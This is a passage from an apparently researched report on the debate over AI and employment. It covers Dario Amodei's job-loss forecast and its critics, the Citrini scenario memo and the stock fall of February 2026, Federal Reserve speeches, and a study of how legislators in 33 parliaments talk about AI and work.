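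Politicians responded to the warning at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a trust fund for workers, paid for by technology companies. Kelly gave the simplest form of the argument about collapsing demand, reasoning that AI companies need customers and people without jobs cannot be customers. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a government agency to hire young people so that their skills would not decay. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, objected that such plans underestimate "the resourcefulness of people" and the private sector's ability to adapt.

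*The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (Office of Senator Sanders, 2025) cited the interview the following month. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued in *The American Prospect* for a tax on AI that would pay for new jobs. Amodei had suggested a fixed rate, but Casar would adjust the rate to keep AI from raising unemployment, much as the US government resets a telephone levy every quarter. Casar accepted that the tax might slow AI adoption and considered that partly an advantage.

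The interview was only partly responsible for this attention. The *Atlantic* had reported unusually high unemployment among new graduates on 30 April, four weeks before Axios published the interview, and a LinkedIn executive had written in the *New York Times* in May that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. Amodei added a numerical forecast with a deadline, and he could not be dismissed as ignorant of the technology.

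### Warnings as marketing

A company that sells automation may gain when people believe automation is about to transform every office, because employers may buy the product for fear of falling behind and investors may pay more for the shares. Within days of Amodei's interview with Axios, CNN's senior business writer called the forecast "part of the AI hype machine" and pointed out that he had cited no research for the 50 percent figure, according to Slashdot's *CNN Challenges Claim AI Will Eliminate Half of White-Collar Jobs*. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, later described fear as "the ultimate sales pitch". The timing of the interview also invited suspicion, because Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models the week before and Amodei spoke to Axios after a day on stage promoting their ability to write code.

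In June 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of presenting AI as so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*). If he was right, the warning would be a step towards regulatory capture. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had asked for transparency rules that would bind Anthropic too. Huang also argued that more productive companies hire more people. A year later, he was still complaining about executives with a "God complex", whose predictions he thought could create shortages of workers in critical jobs (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*).

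In the Axios interview, Amodei answered sceptics by asking "what if they're right?" about the people giving the warning. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejected the common industry view that AI merely needs "better marketing" and wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly perceive that its risks are real. His support for a tax on his own company is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the tax would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors and no legislature was about to pass it.

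Commercial motives could explain almost any statement about jobs. Huang sells chips to the companies building AI and would lose business if alarmed governments slowed them down. In May 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to go public, their chief executives sounded more reassuring about employment, and Rogelberg linked the change to the planned share sales. If fear attracted investors, the executives should have sounded more alarmed. CNN's complaint about missing research is stronger because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Axios supported the forecast mainly with its own conversations with executives and with layoffs at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, which came to about 8,000 jobs, or around half a percent of the layoffs in an ordinary month.

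OpenAI's leaders disputed the forecast too. On a podcast in June 2025, Sam Altman answered "No, I don't" when asked if he believed it, and his colleague Brad Lightcap said OpenAI had "no evidence" of companies replacing entry-level jobs wholesale, according to Barchart. Altman did expect many jobs to disappear, and in May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) accused both companies of "trading in hype and doom" and leaving policymakers unable to tell what was coming. Axios had itself done much to spread such warnings, and in October 2025 it ran another *Behind the Curtain* column, headlined "How an AI job apocalypse unfolds".

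### The FAIR critique

Conor Smyth (2025) blames journalists more than companies. His article *AI job loss hype could serve as smokescreen for Trump recession*, first published by FAIR in August 2025, traces the story to a single statistic: unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.8 percent in April 2025, compared with about 4 percent for all workers. ABC, PBS, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* then ran articles connecting graduates' difficulties with AI.

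Smyth thought the evidence for that connection was thin. Drawing largely on the economics writer Noah Smith and the *Financial Times*, he pointed out that new graduates had been losing ground relative to other workers since the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT. Unemployment had risen among male graduates but fallen among female ones. The men's unemployment was concentrated in construction, while office and administrative support, which AI should threaten more, was doing better. Technology firms had been hiring more graduates since late 2024, and by June the graduate unemployment rate had fallen back to 4.8 percent. Smyth argued that the press played down tariffs and cuts to federal jobs, which he said leading economists considered far more important. If a recession came, the public might blame AI for the effects of government policy. He told the Institute for Public Accuracy that he thought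 this distraction was unintended and that the media were trying to attract attention by playing on existing fears.

Smyth was right that Axios gave critics little room. Its section on "the other side" consists mainly of one sentence Altman wrote eight months earlier. But some of the headlines Smyth objected to were hedged. The *Guardian* phrased its headline as a question, PBS wrote that AI "may be" taking jobs, and ABC attributed the idea to "some experts". CBS was more definite, reporting that employers were replacing new hires with AI. Smyth conceded that AI might be having some effect and that revisions to the jobs figures might reveal it.

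Smyth thought it much more likely that Trump's economic policies would have "tanked the economy" within a year or two. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so that had not happened either, though a few months of Smyth's forecast period remained.

His criticism applies to claims about 2025, but Amodei was talking about the years up to 2030. Journalists confused the two when they used graduates' current troubles to illustrate his prediction, as the *New York Times* did with "May Already Be Here". The weakness of the evidence that AI had harmed graduates by mid-2025 is a good reason to correct those articles, but it is little help in predicting unemployment in 2029.

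### The forecast by December 2026

Unemployment in November 2026 was slightly lower than when Amodei gave the interview. Reaching even 10 percent would require about 10 million more unemployed people. The earliest date in his time range, May 2026, has passed, and about three and a half years remain until the latest, May 2030. That is long enough for such a rise, since the US rate went from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. A financial crisis caused that increase, however, and a similar crisis before 2030 would raise unemployment to the level Amodei warned of without confirming his reasoning.

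Amodei's expectations for the technology have proved much more accurate than his expectations for jobs. By January 2026, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yet in May, job postings for software engineers on Indeed were up more than 18 percent over the year, while postings in general were down. Employment can evidently hold up for some time in an occupation where AI does much of the work.

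Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers. McCrory noted that Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database, and that experts got better results from it. He acknowledged weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, but did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If he is right, the surge Amodei warned of would have to come between mid-2027 and May 2030.

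### Restatements and revisions

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. At the Axios conference in September 2025, he said the outcome was not certain but "likely enough" to justify a warning. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. "Disrupt" is weaker than "wipe out", since it could mean that the jobs change. Repeating "one to five years" also moves the deadline to 2031 if counted from the new essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

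In May 2026, sitting beside the head of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because power became cheaper. Cheaper legal work could increase the demand for lawyers in the same way. Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent until it filled their time. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offered two explanations for the new tone: Amodei had changed his mind, or the old message had become politically damaging while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

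In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* again warned of job loss, describing "a decent possibility" that it would be significant and enduring and saying that this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Amodei denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt. He again proposed taxes on "relevant companies", or a higher capital gains tax, this time to pay for mechanisms such as a universal basic income.

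Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, divides the future into three cases and proposes a response to each:

| US unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, incentives to keep staff, wider access to investment accounts |
| About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs |
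| Unprecedented | New tax revenue, possibly for a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership |

Ten percent unemployment, the lower end of Amodei's 2025 forecast, is now the middle case, and Anthropic calls for new sources of tax revenue only in the worst case. The company also committed $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for research on policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. Axios had described President Trump as quiet on the subject a year earlier, but Fortune (2026) reported his remarks about "giving back something to the public" alongside Amodei's essay.

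The press was still covering the warning at the end of 2026. In September, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presented three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined, but its headline mentioned only the job losses. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs. Readers of that headline would naturally count the five years from 2026. In early December, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Amodei as saying that risks to employment could slow the introduction of AI, and as opposing a unilateral pause by American companies.

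### Who gets heard

Other AI executives had privately told Axios that they shared Amodei's concern. His willingness to voice it on the record made it news, and his position made him more credible on the subject than an academic or a union official would have been. That same week, the investment firm SignalFire published a study finding that large technology companies had cut their hiring of new graduates by 25 percent in 2024. Transformer led with Amodei's forecast and then mentioned the study.

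Most of the prominent people who disagreed with Amodei also ran large companies. Huang, Altman and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs all made headlines by saying mass unemployment was unlikely. This fits the finding of Zai and colleagues that business figures supply more interpretations of AI than anyone except journalists. Economists also joined the debate, but coverage often tied their views to those of the executives. *Fortune*, for example, presented McCrory's findings as a rebuttal of his boss. Smyth's article reached readers through FAIR and small left-wing sites such as Truthdig.

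Amodei could draw attention to a risk that had not materialised because he gave a number and a date. People without such a forecast have a harder time getting attention. The economist Edwards, for example, whom Platformer interviewed, doubts that AI will cause a jobs apocalypse but thinks the United States is badly unprepared for mass unemployment from any cause. Edwards wants better unemployment insurance and healthcare, subsidies for people who move to find work, and a higher estate tax. Those proposals would make sense even if Amodei turned out to be wrong.

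## The Citrini scenario and the stock market fall of February 2026

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, which set off a scare about AI and jobs. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is better known by its online title, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, Citrini's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida, wrote it, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

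On the memo's fictional date, US unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak of about 8,000. That would put it near 5,000, roughly 27 percent below its actual level in late February 2026. In this story, AI has done everything investors hoped, and the economy has broken down as a result.

### The loop, step by step

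In the scenario, the trouble starts in the software industry. By mid-2026, companies find that one developer with an AI coding tool can reproduce much of a subscription product in weeks, so they demand discounts. Software sellers also lose revenue because they charge by the user and their customers are cutting staff. The companies most threatened by AI become its most eager buyers. In October, for example, a fictional version of ServiceNow, a real seller of workflow software, dismisses 15 percent of its employees and spends the savings on AI.

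Other employers follow. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs are down by $15 million. Because buying AI saves companies money, a slump in the scenario does not slow the spread of AI as it would slow the building of factories.

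The dismissed workers find worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and hundreds of thousands of people like her push down the wages of existing drivers and service workers. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are dismissed too. Spending falls sharply because the losses are concentrated among high earners. In the essay, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Shops and manufacturers sell less, protect their margins by buying more AI, and dismiss more people. Van Geelen and Shah describe this as a loop "with no natural brake". The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

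The damage then spreads to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make in place of banks. These funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan in September 2027. The funds can usually wait out losses because their investors cannot withdraw money at short notice. But several of the firms that manage them have bought life insurers and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. Regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and share prices crash in November.

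Mortgages weaken last in the scenario. The $13 trillion US mortgage market depends on borrowers keeping roughly the income they had when they took out the loan. The borrowers in trouble in 2028 have excellent credit records and made proper down payments, unlike many of those who defaulted in 2008, but they have lost their salaries. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year. A full mortgage crisis hasn't begun, but if one does, the scenario projects that the fall in share prices will approach 57 percent.

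The government collects 12 percent less revenue than forecasters had projected, because it mostly taxes wages, and wages and benefits have shrunk from 56 to 46 percent of national output in four years. The story combines job loss, falling demand, lower tax revenue, concentrated wealth and a financial crisis. In it, politicians in Washington debate a "Transition Economy Act", which would pay displaced workers with money from borrowing and a tax on AI computing much like Amodei's token tax, and a "Shared AI Prosperity Act", which would give households a share of AI's earnings. The right calls this Marxism, the left suspects that AI companies helped to write the tax, and neither bill passes. Protesters blockading the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI get more news coverage than the unemployment figures.

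### Monday 23 February

US shares fell the next day. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the S&P 500 lost 1.0 percent, the Nasdaq composite 1.1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent, or 821 points. The Dow covers only 30 companies, and IBM, American Express and Visa are among them. Closing figures from investingLive (2026) show how unevenly the losses fell:

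| Company | Fall on 23 February | In the Citrini essay? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic post about IBM-based software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | No | Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | |
| Mastercard | 5.7% | Yes | |
| PNC Financial | 5.2% | No | |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | Snowstorm |
| Visa | 4.6% | Yes | |

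Shares in the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, both mentioned in the essay, fell at least 6 percent, and shares in Uber, Capital One and Apollo fell 4 percent or more, according to The Edge Singapore.

Journalists and traders explained the day differently. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay "the primary reason" for the selling. Choe's report for AP did not mention the essay. It attributed the fall to investors' continuing fear of AI competition and to President Trump's announcement over the weekend of 15 percent tariffs on imports, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described a market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

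The essay seems to have caused only part of the fall. The two biggest losers in the table had other reasons to fall. IBM had its worst day since October 2000 after Anthropic announced that its programming tool could help modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines (Nazareth, *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*). Investors had also spent weeks selling shares in companies that seemed likely to lose out to AI. In a similar selloff on 12 February, ten days before the essay, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent and the Nasdaq 2 percent, more than either fell after the essay (Choe 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*).

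The timing is ambiguous too. Traders had all of Sunday night to react to the essay, and futures fell, but tariffs could explain that. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written around midday on Monday, reports that the S&P 500 opened almost flat and rose briefly before AI fears took hold. It describes the essay as "said to be" the immediate cause.

The share prices of individual companies are better evidence that the essay had an effect. A tariff on imports is an unlikely reason to sell shares in DoorDash, a food-delivery app. DoorDash, American Express and KKR are in different businesses, and it is hard to think of other news that day that threatened all three. In the essay, American Express suffers most and Visa recovers some of its losses because it is better prepared for new payment systems. The card companies' shares fell in the same order. That could be a coincidence, since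 American Express relies more than its rivals on well-paid customers. Some companies that the essay does not mention, such as PNC, also did badly. The essay probably moved a few dozen share prices by several percent and contributed an unknown part of the market's 1 percent fall.

Statistical work has not separated the causes of the fall. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a broad paper on the uses and governance of AI agents in finance, includes an illustrative event study, which compares each company's share price with the price predicted from its usual relationship to a benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, shares in companies that maintain old computer systems fell 6.4 percent more than expected, and shares in banks, insurers and payment firms fell 2.6 percent more. The study links these falls to Anthropic's news about COBOL. But the three days include the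 Monday after the essay appeared, and the financial group includes American Express and Capital One, both named in the essay. Cheaper modernisation should in any case have helped banks that run old software. The essay may also have affected the benchmark, which includes ServiceNow, the first company harmed in Citrini's scenario.

The fall in share prices greatly increased the essay's audience. In the newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas put the essay's readership on X at 16 million, which is probably a count of views, and listed Bloomberg, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and CNN among the outlets that covered it that day. Attention had shifted from the essay's argument about consumer demand in 2028 to the Dow's 821-point fall.

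### Where the loop might break

Economists and investors replied within days, disputing different steps in the scenario. The market-making firm Citadel Securities disputed the first step, the speed at which companies replace staff. Its reply of 24 February, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), argued that businesses can be slow to adopt a technology that is improving very fast, because adoption tends to follow an S-curve that flattens as the easy uses run out. Flight also argued that the price of computing power would limit automation. If every company tried to automate at once, computing power would become more expensive than people for some tasks. Job postings for software engineers, who should have been the first workers affected, were rising.

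The point about postings has held up, since they were still growing strongly in May 2026. The argument about computing costs is weaker. In the essay, an AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of a manager paid $180,000 a year. If such an agent existed, its price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary. A better objection is that no $200 subscription yet does everything the manager does, as Peter McCrory's findings also suggest.

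A second link is the claim that displaced workers find no comparable work. Paul Krugman answered an older version of it in "The Accidental Theorist" (1997), with an imaginary economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. It has 120 million workers, and each hot dog or bun takes one person two days to make. People always eat the two together, so half the workers make hot dogs and half make buns, producing 30 million of each a day. If a new machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the economy can produce 40 million of each a day, with 40 million people making hot dogs and 80 million making buns. The hot-dog industry loses 20 million jobs, which would look like a disaster to anyone who studied only that industry, but the bun industry gains 20 million and everyone can eat a third more.

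Van Geelen and Shah anticipate this argument. They accept that for two centuries technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but reply that each of those new jobs needed a human. In Krugman's example, this would mean that AI also learns to make buns. Economic models can't settle whether it can, because that depends on AI's abilities. Krugman's example also assumes that people can move between industries at no cost and that total spending keeps up with production.

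That second assumption is the essay's weakest. The essay uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But output always becomes somebody's income, and demand collapses only if the recipients hoard it. The company that cut its payroll by $30 million pays half of that to AI suppliers, who pay chipmakers, builders and power companies in turn, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. In the story, the big technology companies are still spending heavily on data centres. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, complained more generally that a crash caused by too much productivity growth "makes little sense". Bloch, in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, granted that the gloomy case was internally consistent, then wrote a rival memo from the future that started from the same premise and ended in prosperity.

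These replies show that collapse is not inevitable, but they do not show that workers would do well. In "Engels' Pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Factory owners took most of the difference and reinvested much of it, so demand did not collapse, but millions of people gained very little for two generations. If AI had a similar effect, the crash in Citrini's scenario would not happen, but the economic harm would still be severe.

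The links to credit and mortgages drew less criticism, perhaps because they follow fairly naturally once incomes have collapsed. The link to private credit could work without mass unemployment, since a software company can default if its customers switch to a cheaper product. Investors were already worried about this before the essay. By the close on 23 February, Blue Owl, one of Zendesk's lenders in the scenario, had lost 30 percent of its market value since the start of the year.

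The politicians in Citrini's scenario also act more slowly than real ones sometimes have. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs. Citrini argues that everyone understood the pandemic to be temporary, so legislators could promise support without asking how to pay for it indefinitely. The distinction is fair, but a government that acted even for a year or two would interrupt the loop.

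By December 2026, only part of the period covered by the scenario had passed. Unemployment of 4.0 percent in November does not contradict the scenario, which places the surge in dismissals in 2027. The strong demand for software engineers in May does not fit well with it, because in the scenario their job postings are falling sharply by November. Real wages had fallen over the year, as they do in the scenario, but because of inflation of 3.7 percent, whereas van Geelen and Shah were worried about deflation.

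### Fear as a cause

Earlier in February, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing software, had published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay for friends and relatives who did not work in technology. It drew tens of millions of views on X. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what the coronavirus would do, and wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job without him. He did not model the economy or give figures for the outcome. Unlike Citrini, which wrote for investors, Shumer was writing for employees, and he advised them to learn to use the best AI tools, build up savings, and be careful about taking on debt.

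It is sensible for one household to spend less when it fears losing work to AI, but if millions of households do so, demand falls. Robert Shiller, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on asset prices, has argued that fear of machines can depress an economy whether or not the machines take any jobs. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), he says popular stories spread from person to person like a disease and change what people buy. The phrase "technological unemployment" spread through the American press in the early 1930s. Shiller suggests that people who expected machines to replace them put off large purchases, which deepened the Depression and made the story seem true. He treats present-day fears about AI as a new version of the same story.

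Even a small effect per person could matter. If each of about 130 million US households postponed $1,000 of spending, the total would be $130 billion, or around 0.4 percent of annual output. This route to a slump requires only that people believe the essay, so it avoids the first link of Citrini's loop and most of the economists' objections to it. The theory is hard to test. Americans in the 1930s had many other reasons to stop spending, including failed banks and actual unemployment, and the stories may have spread because times were bad. No slump followed the scare of February 2026. Shiller's argument still implies that even a sincere warning can harm the economy, which matters to editors and politicians deciding how prominently to repeat one.

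### The Federal Reserve and legislators

On 24 February, within two days of the essay's publication, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it exaggerated the threat to jobs. He called AI a tool that would not replace people, according to Curran (2026), in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*.

His colleague Lisa Cook gave the more substantial speech that day, without mentioning Citrini. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) said that the economy seemed to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations" and that jobs might disappear before new ones arrived. She explained why the Federal Reserve might be unable to help. It normally fights unemployment by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and spend. If AI raised productivity,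 unemployment could rise even with strong growth and adequate spending. Lower rates would then push up prices without giving displaced workers the skills employers wanted. Cook thought education and workforce policy might be better suited to the problem.

Van Geelen and Shah, like Cook, conclude that rate cuts would fail, but for nearly opposite reasons. In their scenario, consumers have stopped spending and deflation threatens, so a central bank could cut rates without worrying about inflation. Cook was describing unemployment during a boom. Her speech therefore lent authority to the general worry about AI and jobs, but not to the particular mechanism that had frightened investors the day before.

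AI was already on the Federal Reserve's agenda before the essay appeared. Cook had raised the same risk in Miami on 4 February, and Michael Barr, another governor, devoted a speech to the subject on 17 February, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, 2026). The theme of the conference at which Cook spoke was economic disruption, including AI. In *Labor Market Data*, Waller (2026) told the same audience on 23 February that he had spoken about AI often in recent months. Curran's news report covered Cook's remarks and the Citrini selloff together, so a reader could easily have mistaken the speech for a response to the essay.

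By Wednesday 25 February, investors were warming to software shares again and waiting for results from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the market commentary *After Hours Report*. Commentators continued to discuss the scenario after that. On 26 February, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, still described the story as having gripped Wall Street for a week. In India, whose software exporters and currency collapse in the scenario, Bordoloi (2026) published a long rebuttal on 16 March, *A Citrini research blows the AI-doomsday bugle, crashes the market*. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict a burst of alarm followed by fading interest, but a few dated articles cannot show how quickly coverage fell.

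The essay's influence on legislators is harder to trace. The French National Assembly held its round table on AI and employment six weeks later, but the timing alone does not show a connection. In the United States, Mark Kelly and Greg Casar had already proposed in 2025 that AI companies pay for displaced workers, so a similar proposal after February would not by itself be evidence of Citrini's influence. The essay also did not supply the ready-made bill that Kingdon's theory requires. The Transition Economy Act had a name and a source of revenue but no text or tax rate, so legislators could not have introduced it as it stood.

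## What legislators say about AI and work in 33 parliaments and the US states

Two members of Congress, Mark Kelly and Greg Casar, took the economic warnings about AI seriously enough to propose remedies, but their response doesn't show how legislators in general see the issue. To look for a broader pattern, Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches by legislators and ministers in 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. The countries include the United States, Japan, India, Kenya, Argentina and most of western Europe. They are not a random sample, because the two political scientists could use only parliaments whose official records they could recover speech by speech.

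### Measuring attention

Chueri and Törnberg first searched parliamentary speeches for terms related to AI, automation and algorithms in each parliament's languages. They kept the search broad because they could discard irrelevant speeches later but could not recover missed ones, and it returned 19,411 speeches. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each speech in its original language, without information about the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 about AI and work. Of these, 3,076 explicitly connected AI to matters such as jobs, wages or working conditions, and the rest made a looser connection, for example through productivity.

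A human coder labelled 538 speeches to check the model, and the two agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. The model's F1 scores were 0.89 for how speakers described AI's effects and 0.88 for what they proposed, far above the 0.60 that GPT-4o averaged in the 27-country news study. A second coder labelled 190 speeches chosen to be difficult. Agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent, while the F1 score stayed at 0.89 for effects and fell to 0.83 for proposals. These checks cover only the second step, the model's labelling. The initial search would have missed a speech about call-centre closures that never mentioned AI, automation or algorithms.

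In 2023, the search terms for AI matched 1.06 percent of all speeches, and 18.0 percent of those concerned work. Speeches about AI and work were therefore 0.19 percent of the total, or about one in 520. In the first four months of 2026, the terms matched 1.70 percent of speeches, and 33.8 percent of those concerned work, so the share tripled to 0.57 percent, or about one in 175. Legislators talked about AI more, but the larger change was that the proportion of their AI speeches concerning work almost doubled. Each parliament averaged about 1,150 speeches a month, so the number about AI and work rose from roughly two a month to six or seven.

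The small share does not prove neglect, because parliaments also have to debate wars, hospitals and pensions, and unemployment was low in many of these countries. The count also includes speeches that welcomed AI, so the tripling does not prove growing alarm. Among the threats that speakers described, the most common subject was job displacement and lost income (53 percent), followed by control over workers (20 percent), falling behind in the AI economy (15 percent) and skills gaps (13 percent). As in the news studies, the job displacement category includes both layoffs at one firm and mass unemployment. None of the subjects corresponds to a collapse in consumer demand or tax revenue.

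Legislators in Taiwan and Singapore devoted the largest share of their speeches to AI and work. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were more likely than most to describe AI as a threat to workers, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany mostly described it as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution about national rankings because parliaments differ in their procedures and record-keeping.

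### Four kinds of response

Gemini also recorded up to two proposed responses per speaker. Enablement, meaning public support for AI adoption and investment, made up 55.2 percent of responses. Its most common subject was national investment and growth (39 percent), followed by help with adoption, including in the public sector (31 percent). Infrastructure and aid to small firms made up the rest. Much of the enablement category called for governments to spend money, which helps explain why it also appeals to parts of the left.

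Regulation and restriction came second, at 21.8 percent of responses. This category covers limits on how employers use AI, rights for workers, bans, and taxes meant to slow the replacement of labour. The largest part, 36 percent of the category, concerned copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27 percent of the category, or about 6 percent of all responses. Training accounted for 20.6 percent of all responses and included retraining for employees, AI teaching in schools, and the education of AI researchers. The subdivisions are less reliable than the four main categories, because software grouped short summaries of the speeches and the researchers then named the groups.

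Compensation, meaning policy that replaces or redistributes income, made up only 2.3 percent. It appeared in 125 speeches, or about one in every 12,000 that the parliaments recorded. About 80 of these speeches concerned income support, and the other 45 or so concerned shorter working hours. In a 2025 speech on income support, for example, a member of Canada's New Democratic Party linked AI's replacement of workers to employment insurance.

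The definitions partly explain why compensation looks so rare. Chueri and Törnberg count robot taxes as regulation, yet they also cite the lack of robot taxes in compensation speeches as a sign that the ideas in them are underdeveloped. Amodei's token tax, for example, belongs in both categories because it would raise the price of AI and redistribute the proceeds. The limit of two responses could also hide some compensation if speakers tended to mention unemployment benefits last. But even if every speech about safeguards against displacement had proposed a robot tax, counting those speeches as compensation would raise its share to only about 8 percent.

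### Differences between parties

All the main party families spoke about AI and work at similar rates, but they disagreed about what AI would do to workers. Chueri and Törnberg estimated how often each family described a threat or an opportunity, adjusting for country and year. Many speakers described both, so a family's two percentages can add up to more than 100.

| Party family | Description of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
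|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation |
| Green | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Christian democratic, liberal, conservative, radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |

Speakers who saw AI as a threat usually wanted regulation, and those who saw it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted policies to enable it. Social democrats fall in the middle because their average combines these two groups. In 2025 a British Labour speaker accepted that AI would displace workers and offered free training, while in 2026 an Australian Labor speaker called for tighter limits on AI. Training was about equally popular in every party family, perhaps because it suits both people who want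 faster adoption and people who want to protect workers from AI.

Ideology also mattered in Hunter (2026), *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets*, where it significantly affected both party members' concern about job losses and support for rules to protect workers. The study examined interviews, speeches and debates from 2016 to 2025 in countries belonging to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy. Its use of media interviews makes it less likely that the divide is limited to parliamentary debate.

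Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour enabling it, after adjustment for ideology, country and year. Ministers are responsible for economic growth and buy AI for public services, so they have reasons to sound optimistic. The comparison cannot show, however, that taking office changes anyone's views. A British exchange from November 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), fits this pattern. Labour backbencher Catherine Fookes asked what ministers had discussed about AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Andrew Western, replying for the Department for Work and Pensions, listed £23 million for an institute to study AI's economic effects, a plan to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and apprenticeships at data centres that receive government help. He saw "little evidence that employers are replacing workers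 with AI today" and mentioned no new income support for people who lose their jobs.

### The radical right

Speakers from radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity about as often as mainstream conservatives did, and mentioned threats only slightly more often. They might have been expected to sound more worried, because several earlier studies found that workers vulnerable to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

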